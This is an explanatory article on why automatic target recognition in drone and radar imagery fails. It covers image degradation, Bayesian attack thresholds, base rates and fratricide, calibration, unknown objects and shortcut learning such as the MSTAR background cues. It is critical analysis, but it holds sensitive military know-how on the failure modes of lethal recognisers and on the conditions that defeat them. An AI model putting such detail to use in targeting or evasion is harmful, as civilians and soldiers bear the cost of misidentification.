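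SAR images have a grainy pattern called speckle. Each point covers many small reflectors, such as stones and blades of grass, and their echoes combine as waves. Two equal echoes have four times the power of one when they are in step, and they cancel when they are exactly out of step. Neighbouring points in the same field can therefore differ greatly in brightness. In an unprocessed image, the typical variation is as large as the average brightness. A stronger transmitter does not reduce speckle, because it brightens every point by the same factor.

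Speckle comes from the arrangement of reflectors in the scene, so it is not strictly noise, and a second image from exactly the same position would show the same pattern. Engineers reduce it by averaging images from slightly different angles, or by averaging neighbouring points, which lowers resolution.

Video takes up so much data that a drone's radio link usually carries a compressed version, and compression also damages the picture. JPEG, a common format for still pictures, divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores faint, fine detail coarsely or not at all. Strong compression leaves visible block edges and ripples beside sharp outlines. An object at Johnson's limit for recognition is only about as wide as one block, so it can easily lose the details that would show what it is. A person who confirms a target over the radio link may therefore see a worse picture than the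 recogniser on board receives.

### Haze, heat and movement

Haze scatters some of the object's light out of the camera's line of sight and scatters daylight into it, so everything drifts towards the same pale grey. In even haze, contrast C falls exponentially with the distance R:

```
C(R) = C(0) × exp(−βR)
```

β measures how strongly the air scatters light. On the traditional definition, visibility is the distance at which 2 per cent of the contrast remains, which makes β about 3.9 divided by the visibility. With 2 km visibility, about 38 per cent remains at 500 m. At 1,200 m, where the example camera gave even odds of detection in clear air, only about 10 per cent remains.

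If a vehicle has a brightness of 40 and the road beneath it 120, a camera 500 m away in haze of brightness 200 records about 140 for the vehicle and 170 for the road, so the difference shrinks from 80 to 30. Software can stretch the difference back to 80, but this amplifies the noise by the same factor. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which contrast enhancement did not significantly improve recognition.

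Two studies added synthetic weather to pictures and measured how well modern networks could detect drones in them. In *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), snow reduced accuracy most, followed by fog and then rain. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), thicker fog mainly caused the networks to miss drones, while the precision of their detections fell much less. Haze-removal software recovered part of the loss, so the foggy pictures must still have contained some useful information.

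Infrared passes through fog and smoke better than visible light, but a thermal camera has trouble distinguishing an object from its background when the two look equally warm. Metal, soil and plants warm and cool at different speeds, so a parked vehicle may be warmer than the ground in the afternoon and colder before dawn. At some point in between, they look the same to the camera. This thermal crossover typically happens twice a day, in the morning and around sunset.

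Sjaardema and colleagues give a US Army formula for low clutter in which even odds of detection require 0.75 + 0.75/ΔT² line pairs, where ΔT is the temperature contrast in degrees. A contrast of 3 degrees requires 0.83 line pairs, and half a degree requires 3.75. If the example object is 2.4 m in both directions, that drop in contrast cuts its detection distance from about 1,440 m to 320 m.

Vehicles rarely disappear completely from a thermal image, because ΔT includes temperature differences within the target as well as the average difference from the background. A recently driven vehicle still has a hot engine even when its hull is the same temperature as the ground. The camera may then show a bright patch but not the vehicle's outline.

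Motion blur occurs when the image moves during the exposure. In a hundredth-of-a-second exposure, a drone flying sideways at 20 metres per second past an object 300 m away shifts the image in the example camera by two-thirds of a pixel. A gust that turns the camera at 30 degrees per second shifts the image by about five pixels in the same time, enough to smear most of the detail in an object eight pixels wide. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but lets in fewer photons, so at dusk the picture is likely to be noisy, blurred or both.

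*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) tested combinations of resolution, blur and noise on satellite pictures containing more than 24,000 ships. The researchers trained three small networks separately for each level of image quality, so the results show how well the networks could learn to use the information that remained. When each pixel covered ground 2 m wide instead of 1 m, average precision (a score that rewards finding ships and penalises false alarms) generally fell by 3.9 to 7.8 percentage points. Moderate blur or noise alone often made little difference, but severe blur and noise together did more harm than either alone. Each network was trained only once per level, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

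### The same photographs, made worse step by step

A recogniser in the field is not normally retrained when the weather changes. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three networks of different designs to find people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs, using only clear pictures. They then degraded the test photographs in nine ways, at three strengths each. They chose each network's threshold on clear pictures and left it unchanged. Every degraded picture had a clear original, so any difference in the results came from the degradation.

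One test set of 862 photographs, taken from fairly low altitude, showed 1,097 people. A network called YOLOv11 found 89 per cent of them when the photographs were clear. The table gives the percentage it found under five of the degradations.

| Degradation | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 89 | 88 | 86 |
| Motion blur | 79 | 61 | 48 |
| Smoke haze | 81 | 67 | 39 |
| Dust haze | 67 | 27 | 6 |
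| Low light | 18 | 0.7 | 0 |

The three levels of smoke let through an average of 70, 45 and 25 per cent of the light from the scene. With 2 km visibility, the exponential rule gives the same figures at distances of about 180, 410 and 710 m. Recognition would fall more steeply over a real distance, because people would also shrink in the picture. The network found far fewer people in the dust than in the smoke, although the overall contrast was almost the same, so contrast alone does not predict how well a recogniser will do. The simulated dust was browner, patchier and grainier than the smoke, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test which of these differences mattered.

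Low light had the largest effect. At the severe level, which leaves about 1/22 of the original light and corresponds to a dim dusk rather than night, none of the three networks found anyone in either set of photographs. The lack of light is probably only part of the reason. At the mild level, one network found 45 per cent of the people in the set taken from higher up, while another found none in the same pictures, so the second network evidently failed to use information that was still there. Further training on moderately dark pictures raised the share of people found at the severe level from zero to between 6 and 19 per cent. Without that training, YOLOv11 found only 2 of 759 people in 300 real night photographs, but these showed city streets and also differed from its training pictures in ways other than darkness.

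The effect of motion blur depended on the size of the blur relative to the person. Most people in both sets were between 32 and 96 pixels in size, but the severe blur was 16 pixels long in the low-altitude set and 100 in the other. Under severe blur, YOLOv11 found 48 per cent of the people in the low-altitude set and 0.3 per cent in the other. A claim that a recogniser tolerates blur therefore means little without the size of the object in the picture.

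Most of the degradations mainly caused misses, which are hard for an operator to notice because a screen with no detections looks the same whether the field is empty or the network has missed something. Sun glare on water also caused false alarms. In the low-altitude set, severe glare increased one network's false alarms from 33 to 655 and cut its precision from 97 to 51 per cent. False alarms are the greater danger to bystanders, so the type of degradation matters as well as its severity.

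Vinaykumar and Kamasani simulated one degradation at a time, but a storm at night combines several. Their networks also only had to detect whether a person was present. Telling a soldier from a farmer requires more detail, and even a sharp, noise-free picture may not show which one the person is.

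## How does a machine decide when the picture fits more than one object?

Data are ambiguous when they fit two or more different objects or situations, even if there is little noise. For example, a camera might have a close, well-lit view of a lorry parked half behind a barn. The cab and front wheels show clearly, but the hidden half could carry a rocket launcher or a load of hay.

Averaging more frames reduces noise but does not resolve ambiguity. If army tarpaulins had an average brightness of 110 and civilian ones 100, and noise shifted each reading by about 20, a single frame would hardly distinguish them. Averaging 100 frames with independent noise would cut the noise to 2, making the difference of 10 obvious. But if both kinds had an average brightness of 110, averaging would only give a more exact measurement of a brightness that fits both.

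The information needed to identify an object varies from case to case. For the lorry behind the barn, the drone can fly round to the other side. That does not help when civilians and armies use the same model of lorry, because the vehicles look the same from every side and differ only in who is using them and for what. A long tube on someone's shoulder may be a drainpipe or an anti-tank weapon. A closer picture might show a sight or a trigger, unless the person has wrapped the tube in cloth.

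In BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* (2025), a Ukrainian developer named Vadym worries that software may fail to distinguish a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian because both may be wearing the same uniform. His company, DevDroid, makes remotely controlled machine guns that automatically detect and track people. It could enable automatic firing but has not done so for this reason. The guns are ground-based, but a drone's camera would have the same problem.

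Another Ukrainian developer, Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law, told the BBC that an autonomous system can be more perceptive than a person and see a target sooner. That may well be true, but it does not help if the uniforms are identical. A person watching the same video could not tell the soldiers apart either without other information, such as where friendly patrols are.

People often resolve ambiguity from context. Hughes, a legal researcher writing about the image-recognition software of the late 2010s, argues that deep learning cannot comprehend context, and that such software can appear to work as intended when it does not. A network can learn from its training pictures that vehicles beside trenches are usually military, but that pattern may not indicate what a particular driver is doing there, let alone whether a soldier is trying to surrender.

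### Weighing the picture

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a picture can settle:

```
odds after = odds before × P(picture | target) / P(picture | other object)
```

The likelihood ratio compares how often targets produce a given picture with how often other objects do. If one vehicle in five on a road is a target, the odds that a given vehicle is a target are 1 to 4. A picture that targets produce eight times as often as other vehicles changes the odds to 8 to 4, a probability of 67 per cent. If target lorries look identical to other lorries, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. A recogniser may still give such a lorry a high score, mostly because military lorries were common in its training pictures.

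A probability is not yet a decision, because the two possible errors may not be equally bad. Let p be the probability that the object is a target, F the cost of attacking something else, and M the cost of letting a target go. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Attacking is therefore the cheaper choice when

```
p > F / (F + M)
```

If a false attack and a miss are equally bad, the threshold for attacking is 50 per cent. If a false attack is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 99 per cent. The picture doesn't show how bad each error is, so the people who set the threshold have to decide. The Ukrainian investigators who thought a 25 per cent error rate would hardly matter to an attacker with cheap drones were treating a false attack as a minor error, which leaves out the harm to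 the people in a wrongly struck car.

A weapon with a working radio link can also refer the decision to its operator. Suppose F is 9, M is 1, and the operator always answers correctly, but the delay adds a loss of 0.3. Referring the decision then gives the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 30 and about 97 per cent. If jamming cuts the link, the software has to attack or hold back in all of those cases.

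### When targets are rare

A drone searching a wide area might pass 10,000 vehicle-like objects, of which 20 are targets. Suppose its recogniser detects 95 per cent of targets and mistakes 1 per cent of other objects for targets. It then reports 19 of the targets and about 100 of the 9,980 other objects, so only 16 per cent of its reports are right. A report raises the odds that an object is a target 95-fold, but only from 1:499 to about 1:5.

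Haze or dusk can make a recogniser's reports much less reliable. Suppose it views 20 targets and about 10,000 other objects, with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 3 per cent. It then makes 16 true reports and about 300 false ones, so only 5 per cent of its reports are right.

The table shows how misses and false alarms change with the threshold for the recogniser in good conditions, assuming that the scores of targets and the scores of other objects follow bell curves of equal width.

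| False alarm rate | Detection rate | True reports | False reports | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 20 | 499 | 4% |
| 1% | 95% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 12 | 1 | 92% |

The last row, which would appeal to anyone who considers a false attack much worse than a miss, depends on the highest scores among the non-targets. Real scores rarely follow a simple curve in that range, because that is where the look-alikes are. Suppose 30 of the other objects are civilian lorries identical to the 20 targets. At the strictest threshold, the recogniser then reports 12 targets, 18 identical lorries and one other object, and the share of correct reports falls from 92 to 39 per cent. No threshold can raise it above 40 per cent, because the targets and the identical lorries get the same scores.

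### Searching a smaller area

A commander might reply that a weapon should search only a small area around a known enemy position, where the base rate is high, and never among 10,000 vehicles. The arithmetic supports this. In a depot with 20 targets and 20 other vehicles, the recogniser would make an average of 19 true reports and 0.2 false ones, so 99 per cent of its reports would be right. At the error rates for haze, 96 per cent would still be right.

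The improvement comes from knowing where the targets are, not from searching a smaller area. A hundredth of the wide area, chosen at random, would contain about 100 objects and on average 0.2 targets. Searching it would produce about one false alarm instead of 100, but still only 16 per cent of the reports would be right. If the information is out of date and the 20 targets have left the depot, every report is false.

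Look-alikes are a harder problem because they are often in the same places as the targets. If a small area on the front line contains 20 enemy soldiers and 20 friendly ones in the same uniform, about half of the reports will be wrong at any threshold. Narrowing the search therefore helps little where the two sides, or soldiers and civilians, are close together and look alike.

People can also misjudge the base rate, as happened with the American Patriot air defence system in Iraq in 2003. Patriot uses ground-based radar, so its errors were not failures of machine vision. It ran largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the system engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. In two incidents,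 Patriot units fired on coalition aircraft that the system had classified as missiles, killing three crew members.

The board reckoned that the 60 Patriot units in the area could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could lead to a shootdown. At one error per million observations, for example, three million observations would produce three errors on average. Equipment problems contributed along with the low base rate. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the unit that shot down a British Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The US Army later restricted Patriot to manual mode against aircraft, so that a person decides whether to fire.

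### Thirty frames are not thirty observations

Successive video frames share many of their errors because they show the same shadow, viewing angle and chance resemblance. A camera may record 30 frames a second, but together they provide less evidence than 30 independent images would.

Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two frames, which here is also the share of the error variance that all the frames have in common. Averaging N frames divides the rest of the variance by N but leaves the shared part as it was. The remaining variance is ρ + (1 − ρ)/N times that of a single frame, so the N frames are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

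```
N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)
```

If ρ is 0.5, 30 frames are worth 30/15.5, or about two, independent frames. Even 300 frames are worth only about two, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, 30 frames are worth almost eight.

Software that ignored the correlation between frames would greatly overstate how certain an identification is. If each frame has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a target, multiplying the ratios for 30 frames as if they were independent gives about 200 trillion. Two independent frames give a ratio of only 9. With starting odds of 1 to 499, that makes the probability of a target less than 2 per cent.

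The formula assumes that every pair of frames is equally correlated, but frames a few seconds apart are usually less correlated than neighbouring ones, and frames from different directions are less correlated still. A few views from around the barn can therefore provide more information than an hour of video from one side, but extra views cannot distinguish two lorries that look the same from every direction.

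### What a confidence score means

The rule for attacking needs a probability. A recogniser gives a score between 0 and 1, but that score may not be a reliable probability. Calibration is how closely a recogniser's confidence scores match how often it is right. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that in a well-calibrated recogniser, about 70 of every 100 predictions made with 70 per cent confidence are correct.

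To measure calibration, researchers usually group detections with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its detections that are correct. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a recogniser gives 100 detections a score of 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 300 a score of 0.6, of which 180 are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the weighted average is 0.05. The average is small even though the error is large in the group with the highest scores, which are the detections a weapon is most likely to act on.

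Detectors also tend to produce many detections with scores near zero, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists as a drawback of the measure. Objects that a detector misses have no score, so a detector can have a good calibration figure and still miss many objects.

Accurate networks can still be badly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had worsened even as networks made fewer errors. One reason is that training keeps rewarding higher scores after the network already classifies its examples correctly. A simple remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the network's raw scores by the same number before converting them into confidence. This can make the confidence more realistic, but it doesn't change the top class, so it can't correct a wrong answer. Some newer networks are much better calibrated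 to begin with, though a comparison cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that both accuracy and calibration deteriorate when conditions change.

Even a perfectly calibrated score is valid only when targets are as common as they were in the test. If half of the test objects were targets, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. Among 10,000 objects with only 20 targets, an object with the same score has about a 4 per cent chance of being a target.

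When objects in aerial pictures are tiny, it is also unclear which detections to count as correct. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied person detection in 2,898 thermal images taken by drones from heights of 60 to 130 m. The median person filled a box of 12 by 19 pixels. Researchers commonly count a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box is at least half of their combined area. For a person in a box of 4 by 12 pixels, an error of two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically reduces this share to 30 per cent, so the detection counts as wrong even though it is on the person.

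A common calibration method that uses this rule raised the calibration error from 0.069 to 0.076 in the images where people stood out least, apparently because it trained the network to give good detections low confidence. Zhang and Su replaced the rule with a distance measure that penalizes small shifts less. This reduced the calibration error, as calculated with the new measure, and left detection accuracy almost unchanged.

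They also copied people from images where people barely stood out into images where people stood out clearly. The network's confidence rose by an average of 0.15 more than when they copied people between similar images. Copying in the opposite direction lowered it by 0.11. A score of 0.45 could therefore become 0.60, and cross a threshold of 0.5, without any change in the person's pixels. The samples were small (44 and 36 cases), and some of the effect may be reasonable because the surroundings are evidence too. But an operator who sees "person, 0.60" cannot tell how much of the score comes from the background.

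### Objects that are not on the list

Suppose a recogniser can choose only between tanks, lorries and cars, and the camera sees a combine harvester. The network gives each class a raw score, say 1, 4 and 2. To convert these scores into confidence, a classifier typically raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. This gives about 4, 84 and 11 per cent, so the network labels the harvester a lorry with 84 per cent confidence. Raw scores of −9, −6 and −8, which could mean that the object resembles none of the three, give the same percentages, because the calculation depends only on the differences between the scores.

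Many detectors score each class separately and can report nothing, so they may treat an unknown object as background instead of giving it a wrong label. *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes both errors. Mislabeling the object is much more dangerous for bystanders than missing it if the wrong label is a target class.

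A machine that rejects every detection with a low score can still accept an unknown object. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, points out that some unknown objects receive high scores. *OSAD* (2024), a study of aircraft detection in radar images, cites earlier work in which most detectors were overconfident when they mistook unknown objects for known ones.

*Knowing the Unknown* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a detector can give an unknown object a known label. A network that only has to distinguish people from cats can do so by counting legs, so it is likely to classify a horse as a cat. The paper's method also checks for the other features a cat should have, and treats an object with only some of them as probably unknown. The researchers tested it on DIOR, a collection of aerial images, with some classes left unlabelled in training. The basic detector marked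 2.8 per cent of the unknown objects as unknown and gave 1,833 of them a known label. The new method marked 19.9 per cent as unknown and mislabelled 1,143.

Li and colleagues report that their method did better, finding 37 to 59 per cent of unknown objects in five tests on three collections of aerial images. These figures are not strictly comparable with the others, because the choice of hidden classes affects how hard the test is. In a further test on one small collection, the method missed about 40 per cent of the unknown objects but gave a known label to no more than two at any stage. Most of its errors there were therefore missed objects, which are less dangerous than false labels. The hidden classes were everyday things such as storage tanks, tennis courts and vehicles, but a battlefield may contain much stranger objects, including wrecks, decoys and improvised armour.

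Even if a recogniser can label an object "unknown", its users must still decide what the weapon should do about it. Li and colleagues give the example of a new type of destroyer, which is not among the known classes but is still a warship. A weapon that ignores all unknown objects would let it pass. One that treats each unknown object as the nearest known class would be right about the destroyer, but it would also classify the combine harvester as a military lorry, and attack it if such lorries were on its target list.

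## Why does a recogniser that works in one setting fail in another?

A recogniser can also fail on objects it was trained to recognise. One that finds 95 per cent of the tanks in summer pictures of a training ground may find far fewer in a snow-covered town, even if the tanks are the same model. Engineers call this problem distribution shift, which means that the images and labels used to train or test the recogniser differ from those in actual use.

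A distribution here means how often each combination of image and correct label occurs. There are two ways to split up its probability:

```
P(image, label) = P(image) × P(label | image)
                = P(label) × P(image | label)
```

P(label | image) is the chance that a label is correct for a given image, and P(image | label) is how often objects with that label produce that image. A change in setting can alter either probability, and the effect on a weapon depends on which one changes.

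### Changes in images, objects and meanings

A new setting can change how objects look in the images without changing their correct labels. Snow may cover the ground and part of a tank, a new camera may record colours differently, or the drone may approach at a steeper angle that hides the tank's side. The recogniser has had little or no training on such images, so both its detection rate and its false alarm rate can change.

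The mix of objects can also change. Developers may test a recogniser where one vehicle in three is a tank, and it may then fly over farmland with few tanks and many tractors. If the tanks and tractors look as they did in the test, the recogniser detects the same share of tanks, but a larger share of its tank reports are false because tanks are rarer. Its overall false alarm rate may also rise if tractors are the vehicles it most often mistakes for tanks.

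Finally, a recogniser can fail because vehicles that look the same are used differently in the new setting. Suppose an army uses 20 of every 1,000 pickups of a certain model, and a recogniser labels them all civilian. It is right 98 per cent of the time. If the army takes over another 380, the recogniser is right only 60 per cent of the time, although the pickups look the same. The opposite change is more dangerous for civilians, because a recogniser trained on pictures from a front where soldiers drove nearly all such pickups will report a farmer's pickup as a military vehicle.

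These changes often come together. A winter offensive can bring snow, more tanks and commandeered pickups in the same week.

### Operating conditions

Engineers describe a setting by its operating conditions, the state of the sensor, the target and the surroundings.

| | Examples of conditions |
|---|---|
| Sensor | type, wavelength, resolution, noise, distance, height, viewing angle, movement |
| Target | version, direction it faces, turret position, load, damage, dirt, paint |
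| Surroundings | type of ground, plants, buildings, season, weather, light, objects close by |

*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of a decade of research, lists nine difficulties of recognising people from the air. They include overhead views, people who appear at very different sizes in the same picture, light that varies across a wide area, and turbulent air that distorts the image over long distances. Several of the nine get worse as the aircraft climbs.

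The number of combinations grows very quickly as conditions are added. Eight conditions with five possible values each give 390,625 combinations, so ten pictures of every combination would require nearly four million pictures of a single type of vehicle. A network does not need all of them, because it can often recognise the vehicle in a combination that resembles ones in its training pictures. But nobody can be sure in advance which combinations will be similar enough.

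Radar researchers distinguish between standard operating conditions, in which the test pictures closely resemble the training pictures, and extended operating conditions, in which they differ in some important way. High scores usually come from tests under standard conditions.

### Cues that predict the label

The effect of a change in setting depends on which cues the network has learned to use. Training rewards correct labels regardless of which part of the picture they are based on, so a network keeps any cue that predicts the label in its training pictures.

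Suppose 95 per cent of the tanks in a training set stand on sand and 95 per cent of the lorries stand on tarmac. Some vehicles are partly hidden, so their shape gives the right label in only 90 per cent of the pictures. A network that uses only the ground is then right 95 per cent of the time, more often than one that uses only the shape. A network can combine the two, but once it has learned to use the ground, the few errors that remain in training do little to improve its use of shape.

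If both kinds of vehicle later appear equally often on sand and on tarmac, a recogniser that relies on the ground would be right only half the time, which is no better than chance. One that relies on shape would still be right in 90 per cent of cases.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. An ordinary test rarely exposes it, because developers usually test a network on pictures held back from the same collection. The tanks in those pictures also stand on sand, so a network that uses the shortcut scores 95 per cent.

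### The network that learned the weather

The most famous example of a shortcut probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network sorts a set of test photographs perfectly but does no better than chance on a new set. Somebody then notices that the photographer had taken all the original tank pictures on cloudy days and all the ones without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

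*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects many versions of this story, which differ in almost every detail. In different versions, the research took place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the 1991 Gulf War, and the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood. In some, the tank pictures are the sunny ones, while in others the clue is the length of the shadows, the presence of a forest or the way a laboratory developed the film. No version names the researchers or can be traced to a report of the experiment. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus retold it without that word in a book published the same year.

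The story may have started with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where someone presented a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The essay found no evidence that anyone ever confirmed this.

The speakers may have been Laveen Kanal and a colleague, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. That secrecy would help explain why nobody corrected the rumour. Their software compared each point with its neighbours and discarded the overall brightness, as the Tomahawk's scene-matching system later did. It therefore probably could not have learned to recognise the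 weather in the way Fredkin suggested.

The essay argues that modern networks are unlikely to make this particular mistake. Developers routinely vary the brightness of training pictures and usually start with a network already trained on a wide variety of photographs. They can also check which parts of a picture affect the answer. In one such check, covering the tracks in a photograph of a tank affected the network's answer, while covering the sky made little difference.

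According to the essay, networks sometimes learn the wrong cue, but the danger is exaggerated. It cites a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros, in which a car recogniser's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent when the researchers tested it on pictures from a different collection. That is a large loss, but the recogniser had evidently learned something about cars that carried over. Torralba and Efros used an older method, not a deep network. More recent evidence, from radar pictures of military vehicles, is less reassuring.

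### Recognising a vehicle that is not in the picture

MSTAR is a public collection of radar images that the US military released in the late 1990s. It shows ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers and a bulldozer, and researchers have used it as their main test for more than 25 years. In the standard test, they train a network on images taken from 17 degrees below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks classify about 99 per cent of the test images correctly.

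Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how well a network could identify vehicles that had been removed from the pictures. Each picture was 128 pixels square with the vehicle in the middle. Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels in both the training and the test pictures, leaving a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames still named the correct vehicle in 73.3 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With whole pictures, the same type of network scored 99.1 per cent.

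A recogniser could identify a vehicle from the grass around it, *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains, because the collection's makers often recorded all the images of one class against the same background. All the sites were flat grassland, but the height, density and wetness of the plants affect a radar echo. The test images came from similar scenes, so the same clue worked on them. Researchers had pointed this out by 2004, but many later papers still quoted the 99 per cent figure.

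Shaya's experiment shows that the background contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not that a network uses this information when the vehicle is also visible. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, comes closer to showing that. They tested a network trained on whole pictures, and its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent when they removed the background from the test pictures, and to 27 per cent when they removed the vehicle instead. Some of the loss may have occurred simply because the altered pictures looked unlike anything in the training set.

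*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to measure how much each region of a radar image contributes to a network's score for the correct class. The Shapley value is the average amount a region adds to that score over every order in which the regions can be added. Suppose the score is 0 with neither region, 6 with the vehicle alone, 4 with the background alone and 12 with both. The vehicle adds 6 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, an average of 7. The background adds 4 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, an average of 5, so it accounts for 5/12, or 42 per cent, of the score.

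The researchers divided real pictures into vehicle, radar shadow and background, and examined eight networks. The background contributed between 27 and 50 per cent of the score. Its share was highest for the network with the best test accuracy, 98.2 per cent. For that network, the vehicle contributed only 27 per cent and the shadow contributed the rest. Reliance on the shadow is less worrying than reliance on the background, because the shadow's outline depends on the vehicle's shape. On this test, higher accuracy did not mean that a network had learned more about vehicles.

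### When the scene changes

The background still helps a network identify vehicles in ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection, even though it covers 40 models of civilian vehicle in five scenes. In its standard test, Shaya's network scored 90.8 per cent with whole pictures and 63.3 per cent with the vehicle removed, where guessing would give 2.5 per cent. This may be partly because the test divides the pictures at random into a training set and a test set. Pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical, so the test set contains near-copies of training pictures.

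The collection also has a harder test, in which the network trains on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, and the test pictures come from a factory, a town and a wood. This table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Part of the picture shown | Other pictures from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Background without the vehicle | 75.6 | 6.9 |

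In the new scenes, the network did better when Shaya removed most of the background than when it had the whole picture. The background had been a useful clue in the training scenes but was misleading in the new ones.

Removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. Some background remained, because the square kept from each image was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fitted into a box about 45 pixels wide, so roughly two-thirds of the square was not vehicle. The rest of the loss may have other causes that the experiment did not separate, such as differences in how the vehicles reflect radar in the two settings. The training set was also a quarter of the size of the test set, and one of its two scenes contained 11 of the 40 vehicle models.

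The pictures in this test all come from the same collection, with the same radars and the same 40 models. A weapon whose radar images come from another sensor and show a slightly different version of the vehicle faces a larger change than Shaya's network did.

### When the viewpoint changes

Radar images also change with the radar's downward angle, because a steeper angle shortens the vehicle's shadow and changes which parts of the vehicle produce the strongest echoes. Shaya trained networks on pictures from one angle and tested them at others, always with 230 pictures of each vehicle. The results, in per cent, were as follows.

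| Angle in training | Test at 15° | Test at 30° | Test at 45° | Test at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 88 | 55 | 41 | 22 |
| 30° | 59 | 88 | 71 | 30 |
| 45° | 47 | 72 | 89 | 42 |
| 60° | 30 | 39 | 50 | 83 |

On average, accuracy fell by 15 to 20 percentage points for each additional 15 degrees between the training and test angles. The standard MSTAR test barely measures this effect, because its training and test angles differ by only 2 degrees. A diving drone may pass through most of these angles in a single attack.

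Another of Shaya's experiments resembles the case of an army that has pictures of most vehicles from every angle but of a few from only one. The network trained on 30 models at both 15 and 60 degrees, and on the other 10 only at 15 degrees. When Shaya tested it on those 10 at 60 degrees, its accuracy was 9 per cent, lower than the 22 per cent it reached after training with no pictures at 60 degrees.

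The extra pictures had created a new shortcut. In training, every picture from 60 degrees showed one of the 30 well-documented models, so the steep angle became evidence for those models. The network gave one of their names to 90 per cent of the pictures of the other 10, compared with the 75 per cent that random wrong answers would produce. It was right 69 per cent of the time on the 30 models, so a user who checked only those would have had little warning of the problem. If the well-documented vehicles were an army's own and the others were the enemy's, such a recogniser would tend to label enemy vehicles as friendly. If the well-documented vehicles were tanks and the others were buses, it would tend to label buses as tanks, which would be much worse for the people on the road.

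Cameras have the same difficulty with viewpoint. Most photographs on the internet show people and vehicles from the side, at about eye level. From above, a person is mainly a head and shoulders. Nguyen and colleagues report that detectors designed for ordinary photographs lose much of their accuracy on aerial ones. One detector, Cascade R-CNN, lost about 50 per cent on VisDrone, a collection of drone pictures from 14 Chinese cities. Another, Faster R-CNN, lost about 30 per cent on TinyPerson, which shows crowded beaches from a distance.

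Both detectors are several years old, and newer ones may lose less accuracy. The figures also compare scores on different sets of pictures, so they reflect both the unfamiliar viewpoint and the difficulty of the aerial pictures themselves. Many of the people in TinyPerson are less than 20 pixels in size, so even a detector trained only on such pictures would probably lose some accuracy.

### Two cases from the US military

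In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile with a sensor that viewed it at an angle. When the program had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time.

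The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers after the change, not the accuracy the Air Force had measured before it. Simpson considered this confidence worse than the low accuracy, because the program was "confidently wrong". He blamed the training data. An operator who relied on the confidence score would have had no reason to doubt the answers, even though three out of four were wrong.

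The testers changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so the published account doesn't show which change reduced performance the most. Any of them could have contributed. The Scientific Advisory Board had described a recogniser that got worse when only the sensor changed, and Shaya's networks lost most of their accuracy when only the angle changed.

One remedy is to collect pictures from the missing angles, as researchers working on driverless cars do. According to Defense One, this can be very hard for armed forces, which may have a great many pictures of one kind, such as overhead views from satellites, and very few of any other. Chinese or Russian missiles are also much harder to photograph than pedestrians.

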